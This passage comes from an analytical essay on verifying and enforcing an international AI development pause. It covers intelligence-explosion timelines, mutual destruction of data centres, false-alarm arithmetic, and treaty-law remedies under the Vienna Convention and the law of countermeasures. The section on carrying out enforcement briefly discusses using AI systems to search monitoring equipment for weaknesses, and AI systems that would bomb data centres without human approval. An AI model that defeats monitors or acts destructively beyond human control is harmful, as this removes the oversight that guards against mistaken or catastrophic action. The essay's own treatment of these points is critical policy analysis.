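| Year of breakdown | Computing power (2030 = 1) | Duration on the AI Futures Project's estimate | Duration on Gan's assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2033 | 100 | 15 days | 5 weeks |
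| 2040 | 10,000 | 14 hours | 4 days |

The shortest times are hard to believe. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that some steps take time however many chips a project has. If an experiment needs a week to produce a result, nobody can learn from it sooner. If this kind of waiting made up a tenth of the original year, the explosion would take at least five weeks, even in 2040. That would still be too short for monitors that need three to six months to detect cheating.

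Unused algorithms add to the problem. Under Plan A, companies may research new algorithms but have to publish them, and an international consortium decides which ones are too dangerous to use. A cheater could start using all the banned ones at once. More companies and countries would become able to do this through the 2030s, and each might be tempted to go first for fear that another would.

The people who wrote the plan accept much of this. One of them writes that the accumulated computing power could easily make a failed slowdown riskier than no slowdown, so the plan needs a way to destroy that computing power. He still wants to let it grow, because inspectors can guard chips, while published algorithms would leak to covert projects. Plentiful chips also let developers use safer but less efficient methods, such as models that reason in readable text.

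Forethought leans towards the opposite policy, which is to stop building chips and factories and let software improve slowly. It concedes that software is more likely to leak and that the resulting systems may be harder to understand. Its best argument is that a mistake would be easier to correct. If software turned out to be the more dangerous route, governments could still add chips later, but they would struggle to give up trillions of dollars' worth of existing chips.

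A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement would go further and dismantle the chip supply chain, including the factories and the machines that equip them. The commenter guesses that a new race would then take 10 to 20 years to reach the frontier, long enough for governments to repair the deal. One author replied that this was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a covert project with 100,000 hidden chips, which would matter little in a world full of data centres, could be decisive in a world without any.

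A smaller stock of chips would also leave more time to respond, whereas Plan A shortens that time each year and then relies on a very fast response.

### Whether anyone would carry it out

Forethought argues that even a few days could be too long to take to detect a violation. A cheater might compromise the monitoring equipment, perhaps by using millions of expert-level AI systems to search for weaknesses. It could also copy its new models and algorithms to a safe place before its data centres were destroyed, which would give it a head start in the next race.

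Destroying the data centres in time is a separate problem. The cheater might already have disabled the shutdown mechanism in its chips, or be ready to fly in troops to defend its data centres. Forethought suggests keeping each country's forces well away from its own data centres. A third AI power would make this harder. If Europe caught up and put some of its data centres within China's reach, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy them.

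Forethought worries most about whether governments would want to use MACD. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side wants to strike first and suffer retaliation. MACD needs China to destroy American data centres when the United States cheats, but by the same logic China would hold back because it would then lose its own. To prevent a quick rebuild, the two sides would also have to destroy chip factories and AI-run industry, which by then might make up most of the physical economy. Forethought notes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against American export controls on its chips, and expects the pressure against MACD to be far greater.

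The incentives are also lopsided. In 2040 the United States would have 35% of the world's computing power and China 20%, a ratio of less than two to one. If both fell back on their reserves, the ratio would be ten to one. China would be better placed in a race if it left the data centres alone, which makes its threat less credible. The opposite holds for the United States. An American president who regretted letting China catch up could restore much of the old lead by alleging a Chinese violation, real or not, though not all of it, because China would keep the published algorithms and whatever it had learned about making chips. Beijing could still reasonably doubt an accusation from a government that stood to gain so much from it.

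China's gains from the deal may keep it from being signed. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the concessions most likely to attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are also the most likely to make the United States refuse.

Forethought suggests that weak political will could be overcome by programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without human approval. This would make the threat much more credible but also remove the people who might notice that an alarm was false. With the 5% quarterly false-alarm rate used earlier, a system that acted on the first alarm would have an 87% chance of destroying the data centres by mistake within ten years. For that chance to fall to 1%, the system could raise only about one false alarm every 1,000 years. It is hard to see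 how anyone could test a monitoring system to that standard before relying on it.

### Nothing between a quarrel and destruction

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Plan A explains how each country could destroy the other's chips but not how the two would settle a dispute before resorting to that. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that learns on the job. Chinese regulators think it is safe, and American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they "bargain and threaten", and Xi eventually agrees to a ban in both countries.

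The critic thinks an agreement should leave less room for this kind of bargaining, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedures are supposed to do. Governments would hesitate to make their economies so vulnerable without knowing what would happen between the first complaint and the last resort. The episode also shows that many disputes would not be about cheating. Both governments could see exactly what the company was doing, but they disagreed about whether it was dangerous.

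One of the authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and still thought it had chosen correctly. The author argued that research transparency and MACD would improve on the present situation even if governments had to handle each case as it arose, and said the team would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. This is a fair defence of Plan A compared with having no deal, but it doesn't address the critic's point that the missing procedure makes a deal less likely.

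In the same exchange, the critic compares MACD with nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect a missile launch, and both sides know this. Evidence of a dangerous AI programme would be more like a panel of quarrelsome experts concluding that missiles might have been launched. Leaders would therefore expect MACD to be used less often against AI dangers and more often for other reasons. China might trigger it because its economy depended less on AI chips than America's, or an unstable president might trigger it on impulse.

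The comparison seems right for ambiguous violations, which will probably be the most common kind, but some violations would be clearer. If a state sent troops to guard a large data centre or removed its monitoring equipment, both sides would know that something had happened, and there would be few innocent explanations. A rule could reserve destruction for acts like these, much as an earlier rule reserved its harshest penalty for an open refusal to pay. But this would not help against a cheater who left the monitors in place and fooled them.

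### False alarms and missed cheating on the authors' own estimates

The author who ranks breakdown above covert projects as a risk gives a slowdown about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years, drawing on a co-author's supplement about how such deals decline. He estimates about a 20% chance that a covert project overtakes the deal or comes close enough to force the other side to act. Both figures are personal judgments, not results from a tested model. Another supplement's median estimate is that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power.

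He considers breakdown slightly better than being overtaken, by a factor of about 1.3. If this means that being overtaken is 1.3 times as bad, breakdown accounts for nearly two thirds of the combined expected loss (50 against 26). False alarms would cause only some of those breakdowns, since an election or a war can also end a deal.

The same factor gives a threshold for ending the deal. If the loss from a breakdown is 1 and the loss from being overtaken is 1.3, ending the deal brings a loss of 1 whether or not the suspect is guilty. Waiting brings a loss of 1.3 only if the suspect is guilty and goes on to win. If the probability of that is p, ending the deal is better only when 1.3p is greater than 1, so p must be above 77%. This is very close to the 79% from Gan's payoffs, although the inputs are quite different. In the running example, it would take three independent alarms to reach the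 77% threshold.

The factor might instead compare how good the two outcomes are. The same author gives a well-run Plan A a 95% chance of leading to a great future, and no slowdown a 20% chance. Suppose a breakdown also leaves a 20% chance, and being overtaken is 1.3 times worse, leaving about 15%. The threshold then rises to 94%. On either reading, a missed cheater does only slightly more harm than a false alarm, because a government that ends the deal after catching a cheater still loses its benefits.

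MACD could raise or lower these figures. If destroying the chips worked as planned and did only half as much harm as a breakdown into a race, the threshold would fall from 77% to 38%, and two independent alarms would be enough. If destroying most of the economy were worse than being overtaken, no amount of evidence would justify carrying out the threat, and it would make sense only as a deterrent that nobody expected to use.

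Destruction is also a strange response to a covert project. The threat might discourage a state from starting one, but carrying it out would strengthen the project relative to everyone else. Astral Codex Ten reports that the plan's authors expect to trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. If those hidden chips still worked in 2040, they would be a negligible share of the world's computing power. Destroying the declared data centres would leave the world with only its reserves, and the hidden chips would again be about 1.5% of the total.

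### Slowing the chips instead of stopping them

If each chip needs its own "continue" messages, the rival could in principle respond more gently by withholding them from only half the chips, or nine tenths. The critics and authors discussed above treat the messages as an on/off switch. The nearest proposal is an extension of MAIM that would gather most frontier computing power into a few monitored facilities. States and an international body could then halt dangerous work by degrees, starting with collective off-switches and ending, in extreme cases, with unilateral intervention. This is a graduated scheme for stopping AI projects, but not quite a way to slow chips.

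A partial cut would slow research by less than the share of chips it idled.

| Chips without permission | Remaining pace on the AI Futures Project's estimate | Remaining pace on Gan's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 71% |
| 75% | 38% | 50% |
| 90% | 20% | 32% |
| 99% | 4% | 10% |

The main benefit would be to give inspectors time to find out whether the alarm was true. If a suspected cheater were two weeks from a breakout, idling 90% of its chips would stretch this to ten weeks on the AI Futures Project's estimate. If the alarm was false, the messages would resume and the data centres would be intact.

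A partial cut could also produce evidence of cheating, because an innocent state's chips would go idle and its data centres would draw less electricity. If a site kept drawing full power after losing most of its permissions, someone had probably tampered with the controls, which would be a much clearer sign of defection than a disagreement among experts. The test would miss a cheater who let the declared chips go idle and trained on hidden ones.

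The chief danger of slowing a rival's chips is that the measure is mild enough to be used too readily. Either government might be tempted to use it during a trade dispute, though neither would lightly bomb a data centre. The accused state could slow the accuser's chips in return, starting a tit-for-tat feud. By the 2030s the same chips might run hospitals and banks as well as laboratories. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises the plan as separating frontier training centres, which would publish what they do, from centres that serve customers, which would stay private. A partial cut could start with the training centres and spare the others, as long as inspectors could tell when a state had moved its training to a customer centre.

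## Material breach under the Vienna Convention

Plan A's critics wanted to know what would happen between the first complaint and the last resort. If an AI pause were a treaty, international law would provide part of the answer even if the treaty's drafters did not. The main rule is Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which lets a state respond to a serious breach in several ways, from suspending a single clause to ending the treaty. But it applies only if another party has actually committed a breach, which an alarm does not establish.

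### Which breaches count

The Vienna Convention recognises two kinds of material breach (FCDO, 1980). A state can repudiate the treaty in a way the Convention does not allow, for example by announcing that the pause no longer binds it, or it can break a rule that the treaty needs to achieve its "object or purpose".

A ban on large training runs would be essential to a pause, and a duty to admit inspectors probably would be too. The International Law Commission, the body of UN jurists that drafted the Convention, explained in a commentary reprinted in the United Nations records of the Vienna conference that it preferred "material" to "fundamental" because an ancillary provision can be a major reason for a state to join a treaty. Inspection would be such a provision for an American government that doubts it can verify Chinese promises. A state that locked inspectors out of a data centre might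 therefore commit a material breach even if nobody inside was training anything, and the lockout would be much easier to prove than a secret training run.

The definition depends on the importance of the provision violated, whatever the size of the violation. Read literally, it would make a training run 1% over the limit a material breach. The Commission is very unlikely to have intended this, since its members agreed unanimously that only a serious breach should justify ending or suspending a treaty. Ceylon complained in 1967 that it would often be hard to tell whether a breach was material, according to AALCO, a legal organisation of Asian and African governments. Drafters of a pause could avoid this problem by listing the violations that count as material, because Article 60 allows a treaty to have its own provisions on breach.

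### Who may respond and how far they may go

| Number of parties | Who responds | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| Two | The other party | End the treaty, or suspend all or part of it |
| More than two | All the other parties, if unanimous | End the treaty or suspend all or part of it, either with the offender alone or among all parties |
| More than two | A party that the breach specially affects | Suspend all or part of the treaty between itself and the offender |
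| More than two | Any party except the offender, if the breach radically changes every party's position | Suspend all or part of its own obligations towards everyone |

The last row is paragraph 2(c), which the Commission wrote with disarmament in mind. Under a trade treaty, a state can usually raise tariffs against one offender and keep them low for everyone else, but it cannot rearm against only one country. The Commission saw that when one party broke a disarmament treaty, another would have to choose between breaking its promises to innocent parties and leaving itself exposed to the offender's weapons. Paragraph 2(c) therefore lets it suspend the treaty without the others' agreement. An AI pause among several countries would almost certainly qualify, because a state that trained a new frontier model in response to a breach by China would also have that model in its dealings with Britain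 and India.

This protection makes a large coalition more fragile. If ten states each had an independent 10% chance of using the right after a breach, there would be a 65% chance that at least one would.

Article 60 does not require an all-or-nothing response. In a pause with more than two parties, a state acting alone can use it only to suspend the treaty, not to end it, so grim trigger would need the agreement of all the other parties. A state can also suspend one part of the treaty, for example by lifting the limit on medium-sized training runs while keeping the limit on the largest ones and continuing to admit inspectors. The Commission's draft allowed partial suspension only for the other party to a bilateral treaty and for specially affected parties. The final text allows it in every case in the table.

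Article 60 does not expressly require the response to a breach to be proportionate. After a material breach, the other party to a bilateral pause may end the pause even if a short suspension would have been enough. A legal duty to respond proportionately comes from the separate law of countermeasures.

### Who decides whether a breach has occurred

The Commission stated that even a serious breach does not end a treaty automatically, and that a state may not simply allege a violation and pronounce the treaty over. Article 60 lets a state "invoke" the breach as a ground for acting. If the accused state denies the charge, the two states must try to settle the dispute peacefully.

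In the running example, a single alarm is true about 17% of the time. A government that used Article 60 to suspend the pause after every such alarm would lack a legal ground about five times in six. In those cases, it would violate the pause by resuming development, and its good faith would probably not excuse the violation.

No court would automatically hear the case, because the International Court of Justice (ICJ) needs the consent of both states and neither the United States nor China accepts its general jurisdiction. Some members of the Commission wanted to make judicial settlement compulsory, but others thought this unrealistic, and the draft left it out. According to the commentary in the United Nations records, if talks reached deadlock, each government would have to judge the situation for itself and "act as good faith demands". Either government could also take the dispute to the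 UN, but both countries have a veto in the Security Council.

The Commission knew that governments might abuse this freedom. It noted that in many past cases, a state had decided to leave a treaty for other reasons and then alleged a violation as a pretext. The accused state usually replied by contesting the facts. Some jurists thought that an injured state needed a broad right to end a treaty because there was no effective machinery to enforce it, while others worried more about trivial or invented charges. Drafters of a pause face the same choice when they set the threshold for a response. Unlike the drafters of a general convention, they could also create a joint inspectorate and agree to accept its findings.

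### Three months' notice and the response window

Under Article 65, a state that wants to end or suspend a treaty because of a breach must notify the other parties of what it proposes to do and why. It must then wait at least three months, "except in cases of special urgency". If nobody objects, it may go ahead by sending a formal instrument to the other parties.

Whether this wait is too long for a pause depends on the response window. The next table uses Gan's windows and assumes, as before, that monitors find a secret programme four months after it begins and that restarting takes one month.

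| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Time to spare without notice | Time to spare after three months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 2.1 | Too late by 0.9 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.7 | Too late by 2.3 |

The notice period becomes too long after about 14 months. If the state could prepare its restart while it waited, this would happen after about 18 months.

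These figures assume that the accused state stays silent, which is unlikely. A cheater would object to gain time, and an innocent state because the charge was false. The parties must then seek a solution by the means listed in Article 33 of the UN Charter, such as negotiation, mediation or arbitration. If they find none within 12 months, Article 66 lets either of them start conciliation. The conciliators have another 12 months to report, and their report is not binding. The first 12 months alone are as long as the whole window at the start of Gan's pause.

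The exception for special urgency only shortens the time that a state must wait for an objection. It doesn't remove the duty to seek a solution once someone objects. At the Vienna conference, Uruguay proposed that a state alleging a material breach could suspend the treaty at once if it had accepted in advance the UN Charter's obligations to settle disputes peacefully. Switzerland and Japan wanted the treaty to stay in force during the dispute unless the parties agreed otherwise or a tribunal intervened. The Convention contains neither rule, but Article 42 allows suspension only under the treaty or the Convention, which suggests that the pause would continue during a dispute. A state that wanted to act sooner would probably have to rely on the law of countermeasures.

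Uruguay's idea may suit an AI pause better than it suited treaties in general. A pause agreement could permit a brief suspension on strong evidence of a breach and require both sides to accept an immediate inspection. This would protect a state that had little time left to respond, and let a wrongly suspected state clear itself quickly.

Article 68 is the most useful part of the procedure for dealing with false alarms, because it lets a state revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect. The Commission found the reasons for encouraging a change of mind very strong, although some governments thought the rule gave the state too much freedom. Suppose that a government gave notice after every alarm in the running example and spent the three months on a second, independent check with the same error rates. It would withdraw about 52 of its 59 notices, some 47 of them against innocent states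 and five against cheaters the check had missed. But a government that thinks an alarm is probably false could hardly claim a breach in good faith, so a pause would also need a milder notice that expresses only suspicion.

Under Article 45, a state loses the right to rely on a breach if, after learning the facts, it agrees that the treaty remains in force or behaves as though it accepts this. An official who quietly ignored a proven violation might therefore give up the state's right to invoke it later. It would be safer for the government to tell the other side that it has seen the evidence, has chosen not to respond for now and reserves its rights. This would also let the other side see that the government was being generous.

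### Suspending a pause that has to resume

Ending a treaty releases the parties from further duty to perform it. To restore their obligations, they would need a new agreement, and if that were a formal treaty, the United States would need another two-thirds vote in the Senate. Suspending a treaty leaves it in existence. Under Article 72, the parties are released from performing it during the suspension, but they must "refrain from acts tending to obstruct the resumption of the operation of the treaty".

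The Commission's draft barred only acts that tended to make resumption impossible. Mexico proposed also barring acts that would frustrate the treaty's object, but the drafting committee settled on "obstruct" without mentioning the object. The final wording is broader than the draft, since an act can obstruct resumption without making it impossible.

Article 72's duty not to obstruct the resumption of a suspended treaty is hard to apply to an AI pause, because a state cannot undo a model's training. It can delete the weights, the numbers that training produces, but it would struggle to prove that it had kept no copy, and its researchers would remember how they built the model. If Article 72 barred everything irreversible, a suspended pause would still forbid most of what the suspension was supposed to allow, so training alone probably does not violate the duty. Publishing the weights might,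 because a resumed pause could not keep that model out of circulation. Removing monitoring equipment or moving chips to undeclared sites would be a clearer violation, since nobody could then check that the pause had resumed.

A late suspension is the difficult case, because progress in Gan's scenario is fastest late in the process. If a state used the suspension to build a system that could automate AI research, the parties could still formally resume the pause, but it would protect them much less. I think this would come close to obstruction, though the Convention does not settle it. Drafters could set a capability ceiling that applied even during a suspension and require each side to place any new model in sealed storage. They could also exempt inspections from suspension.

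### What courts have required

International tribunals have been slow to accept that one state's conduct released another from a treaty. The commentary in the United Nations records describes an early case in which Peru argued that Chile had prevented a plebiscite their treaty required. The arbitrator, President Calvin Coolidge, replied that Chile's abuses would have to be serious enough to frustrate the purpose of the agreement, and that Peru had not shown that they were.

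The ICJ accepted a claim of breach in its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia. The UN General Assembly had ended South Africa's mandate to govern the territory, and the judges treated this as a lawful response to deliberate and persistent violations that destroyed the mandate's purpose. South Africa had not agreed to the termination, but the Court held that a wrongdoer's consent could not be required. The facts were easy to prove because South Africa had openly refused UN supervision and published its apartheid laws. The judges saw no need for more evidence about the purpose of those laws.

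In the 1997 Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that Hungary had given notice to end a treaty too early. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989, citing environmental dangers, and Czechoslovakia began to build "Variant C", which would divert the river on Czechoslovak territory. On 19 May 1992, Hungary announced that it would end the treaty six days later. Czechoslovakia had built much of Variant C by then, but the court held that it broke the treaty only when it diverted the river that October.

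A pause could not safely follow the same timetable, because it might be too late to respond once a secret training run had begun. A hidden data centre, like the unfinished canal, would be preparation for a breach but not yet a breach. The treaty would therefore have to forbid such preparations, including undeclared data centres and stocks of chips, so that other states could act before the run began.

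Hungary had also weakened its case by breaking the treaty first. The Court found that Hungary had no right to suspend and abandon the works, and that the other side had no right to put Variant C into operation (Kobol Benda, 2023, *Gabčikovo-Nagymaros Project Case Judgment*). The treaty remained in force even though both sides had violated it. A government that resumed AI development because of a false alarm might likewise find it harder to rely on a real breach later, even though the pause would still legally bind both sides.

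The Interim Accord case concerned a smaller violation. In 1995 Greece promised not to object if its neighbour, now North Macedonia, applied to join international organisations under a provisional name. North Macedonia sued in November 2008 because Greece had objected to its joining NATO (ICJ, *Application of the Interim Accord of 13 September 1995*, 2011). One of Greece's defences was that it had been responding to a material breach, because North Macedonia had displayed a symbol in 2004 that the accord forbade. The ICJ (2011) held that the display was not a material breach, and that Greece had failed to show that its 2008 objection was a response to it. Judge Simma (2011), writing separately, stressed that the violation was isolated and had stopped after Greece complained.

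Much the same would probably apply to a laboratory that exceeded a training limit once and stopped when its government found out. The ruling also suggests that a state cannot wait years to raise old violations as justification for something it wanted to do anyway. It would need a record showing that it complained at the time and that its response addressed that complaint.

The disputed acts in these cases were public laws, a diverted river and a symbol on display. None was secret, so the judgments give little guidance on how to prove a hidden training run with intelligence that a government does not want to reveal. Even after the Interim Accord judgment, *Reactions to Non-Performance of Treaties in International Law* (2012) called it "still problematic" to identify the range of lawful responses to a broken treaty.

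### How far the rules bind the United States and China

The United States signed the Convention in 1970 but never ratified it. China joined in 1997 but rejected Article 66, which covers conciliation and the International Court of Justice. The Convention itself would therefore not govern a pause agreement between them, but customary international law would, and it contains many of the same rules. The State Department considers many of the Convention's provisions to be customary law, and the United States relied on material breach when it suspended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019.

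In the Namibia opinion, the ICJ said that the rules on breach codified custom in many respects. In Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros, it noted that the parties agreed that Articles 65 to 67 at least generally reflect custom and rest on a duty to act in good faith. It is more doubtful that custom includes the exact periods of three and 12 months. The US government could accept that it must give notice and listen to the reply but argue that three weeks is enough. Drafters who want a particular period would be wise to write it into the pause agreement.

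### Leaving or suspending without a breach

A state often does not need to prove a breach, because many treaties let it withdraw. Arms control treaties typically allow this when a party itself decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the party must explain those events and give three months' notice. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 allows withdrawal only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it. The state must then give 12 months' notice, a period that the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) defends as protection for the other parties. In Gan's example, a state that suspected a secret programme could lose its whole response window during the notice period.

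A standard withdrawal clause would favour an all-or-nothing response, because it would make leaving a pause legally easier than suspending part of it. Article 44 requires a state using a withdrawal or suspension clause to apply it to the whole treaty, unless the treaty says otherwise or the parties agree. A government that feared defection could therefore leave the treaty on its own judgment, but would have to prove a material breach before it could suspend a single limit.

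Drafters could reverse this with Article 57, which lets a treaty set its own conditions for suspension. It also lets the parties suspend a treaty at any time if they all agree. In Green and Porter's cartel model, nobody has cheated when the members begin a price war, so a rule that required a breach could never authorise the response that holds the cartel together. A pause treaty could similarly provide that two confirmed alarms suspend certain limits for three months, without accusing anyone. A compliant state could accept that more easily than a finding that it had broken the treaty.

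The two governments might also prefer a political pledge. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, which excludes pledges that the parties do not intend to be legally binding. The State Department considered the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran a pledge of this kind. If an AI pause took the same form, either side could resume development after a single alarm without breaching a treaty, and it would have no legal duty to notify the other. That would make a quick, limited response easier, but a complete exit would be just as easy. A pledge can still include a notice period and a schedule of responses, and governments may well follow them to protect their reputations or to keep the other side pausing.

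## Proportionate countermeasures

A state that cannot wait three months to suspend a treaty, or that faces a breach too small to justify suspension, may still be able to take a countermeasure. A countermeasure is a proportionate but otherwise unlawful act meant to get another state to end its own unlawful act. The rules come mainly from the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission (2007) adopted in 2001 and later published with a commentary. The Articles are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly only took note of them, according to an annotated copy of the International Law Commission (2001) report, but international tribunals had accepted countermeasures well before then.

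A countermeasure leaves the treaty in force. Suppose state B locks inspectors out of a data centre, and state A responds by withholding the monthly reports that the pause requires it to send B. A still owes the reports, but Article 22 excuses it for withholding them, though only as long as the conditions for a countermeasure hold. Suspension under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention temporarily lifts the duty itself, but requires a material breach. Countermeasures can also be used against minor breaches, according to editorial notes on the Arbitral Tribunal's *Air Services Agreement Case* (1978).

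| Response | What the other state must have done | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Retorsion | Nothing | Unfriendly acts that break no obligation |
| Countermeasure | Broken any obligation it owes the responding state | Withholding an obligation for a time, without force |
| Suspension under Article 60 | Committed a material breach | Suspending treaty obligations |
| Self-defence | Carried out an armed attack | Necessary and proportionate force |

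Embargoes, limits on diplomatic contacts and an end to voluntary aid are usually retorsion, which needs no legal excuse, whatever the motive. Self-defence is the only one of the four responses that allows force, but a secret training run is not an armed attack and so would not justify it.

### Conditions for taking a countermeasure

The other state must actually have broken an obligation. If a company carried out the forbidden training, the accuser would have to show that the company's government was responsible, perhaps because the pause required it to control its companies. The accuser must then call on the other state to stop and make amends, and must also announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate. It can do all this at almost the same time, so the procedure might take days rather than the months needed to suspend a treaty.

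Article 52 also lets a state take urgent countermeasures without giving notice or offering to negotiate, but the state must still make the initial demand. The Commission had in mind a state that might move its money out of foreign banks before anyone could freeze it. Under a pause, an accuser might use this exception to hold back promised chips that were about to leave port.

A countermeasure must not involve force or the threat of it, violate fundamental human rights, or breach the inviolability of embassies and diplomats. It also must not interrupt a procedure for settling the dispute. If the pause treaty created a joint commission to rule on alleged breaches, A could stop sending data to B but could not boycott the commission.

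A must end the countermeasure as soon as B has stopped its violation and made amends. A must suspend it earlier if the violation has stopped and a court that can bind both sides is hearing the case, unless B obstructs the proceedings. A should choose a measure that, as far as possible, lets it resume its own obligations afterwards.

A countermeasure resembles a temporary suspension, but it ends when the offender complies rather than on a fixed date. That gives a guilty state a reason to stop sooner, but an innocent state has no breach to end, and an accuser that remains convinced will treat each denial as a continuing breach. The Articles let a treaty replace their rules with its own, so drafters could set an end date or require countermeasures to stop once the suspect passes an inspection. They could also require states to get permission before taking countermeasures, as the World Trade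 Organization (WTO) does before a member retaliates against another for failing to follow its rulings.

Countermeasures work less well in a pause with many parties, because they excuse a breach only towards the offender. During the First World War, Germany retaliated for a British violation of the rules on contraband by adding goods to its own contraband list, and sank a Portuguese ship that carried them. The tribunal in the *Cysne* case held that Britain's violation did not excuse Germany's treatment of Portugal. Similarly, if the United States had promised a pause to China, Britain and India, and answered a Chinese training run with one of its own, it would have an excuse towards China but not towards Britain or India. A measure aimed only at China, such as withholding chips, would avoid this problem.

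Article 54 leaves open whether states not injured by a breach can also take countermeasures. When Poland imposed martial law in 1981, the United States and other Western countries suspended landing rights for Polish and Soviet airlines without following the procedures in their air treaties. The Commission cited several such episodes but found the practice too limited to settle the question.

### How tribunals have judged proportionality

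In 1914, Portuguese troops in Angola killed three members of a German delegation after a series of misunderstandings that involved poor interpreting, as Quimbee's *The Naulilaa Case (Port. v. F.R.G.)* explains. Germany attacked the post at Naulilaa and several others without first demanding redress. In 1928, arbitrators ruled the attacks unlawful. According to *Does One Illegality Merit Another?*, two of their reasons were that the attacks were disproportionate and that Germany had not tried to negotiate. The arbitrators also found that the killings had not violated international law, so Germany had no breach to respond to.

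By then the damage had spread beyond the two countries' dispute. According to *Naulila 1914*, African forces took advantage of Portugal's defeat to drive its troops out of southern Angola, and in 1915 Portugal counter-attacked and occupied all of Kwanyama territory.

The Naulilaa case concerned armed reprisals, which the UN Charter now forbids, but later tribunals kept its requirement of proportionality. The 1928 requirement was loose and ruled out only reprisals "out of all proportion" to the original act.

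The Air Services case was about a much smaller dispute. Pan American wanted to fly from the American west coast to Paris and move its passengers to a smaller aircraft in London. France thought its air agreement with the United States did not allow this, and in May 1978 it refused to let the passengers off in Paris. The United States proposed arbitration the next day. Later that month it ordered a ban on French airlines flying to the west coast through Montreal for as long as the French ban lasted, but it never enforced the order because the two governments signed an arbitration agreement in July.

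The American ban would have cost the French airlines rather more than France's action cost Pan American, but the Arbitral Tribunal found that the ban was not clearly disproportionate. The arbitrators said they could judge proportionality only approximately and had to consider the principle at stake as well as the money. The United States had similar agreements with many other countries, so France's position threatened American aviation policy as a whole. Paul Reuter, one of the three arbitrators, accepted this test but seriously doubted that the ban passed it.

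In *Case Concerning Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), the importance of the rights at stake counted against Czechoslovakia, the injured state. Hungary had broken the treaty first, but Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the Danube, taking control of a shared river and depriving Hungary of its fair share of the water, with continuing effects on the local ecology. The judges found this disproportionate without comparing the two sides' financial losses.

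Article 51 is stricter than the two older awards. It requires a countermeasure to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights in question. The Commission chose this wording because a rule against clearly excessive responses might have left too much room for abuse.

### Who pays for a false alarm

A state that takes a countermeasure based on its own reading of the facts "does so at its own risk", in the Commission's words. If the suspected state turns out to be innocent, the accuser has broken its own obligations without an excuse and owes reparation. The Commission rejected a softer reading of the Air Services award, which refers to a violation "in one State's view", because France had in fact broken the agreement and the arbitrators never decided whether an honest mistake would have been enough.

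This liability could discourage the opportunistic accusations that one-sided penalties encourage. Suppose that after an alarm the accuser develops AI for a quarter while the suspect stays paused. Under Gan's payoffs, the accuser gains 0.7 and the suspect loses 1.9. The table shows what happens if the accuser must repay the suspect's whole loss whenever it cannot justify its response. It uses the running example, with independent alarms and a 2% prior.

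| Alarms | Chance that the suspect cheated | Accuser's expected gain if it can prove every true breach | If it can prove only half of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | −0.88 | −1.04 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.08 | −0.56 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.61 | −0.29 |

If the accuser can prove every true breach, it does better to wait until cheating is at least 63% likely, which takes two alarms. That caution is sensible. But if half of the true breaches rest on intelligence it cannot reveal, responding leaves it worse off even after three alarms. These figures leave out the benefit of deterring later cheating, so a real government would be somewhat more willing to act. Liability could still make an honest government too cautious, even as it restrains a dishonest one.

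In principle, a state that relies on a countermeasure to excuse its own breach must justify it, so an innocent suspect would not have to prove that it has no secret programme. But this helps the suspect only if a court or tribunal hears the case, and no court would do so automatically. On these payoffs, innocent suspects would have to win full compensation at least 37% of the time to make inventing an alarm unprofitable. Drafters who want liability to matter would therefore have to include compulsory arbitration.

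Without a tribunal, an innocent suspect can still answer the mistaken countermeasure with one of its own. Its response would be lawful, but could lead to the same feud as under tit-for-tat. The Arbitral Tribunal recognised this danger, writing that countermeasures should be "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party" and that states should use them with great moderation. Retorsion is safer after a weak alarm, because it is lawful whether or not the suspect cheated.

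### One suspected training run

Suppose A and B are the only parties to a pause treaty, and A suspects that B has carried out one undeclared training run above the agreed limit. A's permitted responses depend on what A has promised B and on whether the suspicion is true.

| A's response | If B has complied | If B has broken the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold data that A shares voluntarily | Lawful | Lawful |
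| Withhold data that the treaty requires | Unlawful | Lawful as a countermeasure |
| Limit chip exports that A never promised | Lawful | Lawful |
| Withhold chips that A promised to supply | Unlawful | Lawful as a countermeasure |
| Carry out a matched training run | Unlawful | Possibly lawful as a countermeasure |
| Resume development in full | Unlawful | Too much for a countermeasure, but possible after a material breach |
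| Bomb the data centre | Unlawful | Unlawful |

Withholding required data is perhaps the easiest countermeasure to defend, because A can resume sharing the data at any time and the United States has used this countermeasure under the New START nuclear treaty. But B's monitors would know less about A and might raise more false alarms. If their false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 10%, the chance that a single alarm against A was true would fall from 17% to 9%.

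If the target state has not committed a breach, chip limits are lawful only if no trade agreement forbids them. WTO members could disagree about whether one does. When Western countries banned Argentine imports in 1982, after Argentina took control of part of the Falkland Islands, governments disagreed about whether the security exception in world trade rules covered the ban.

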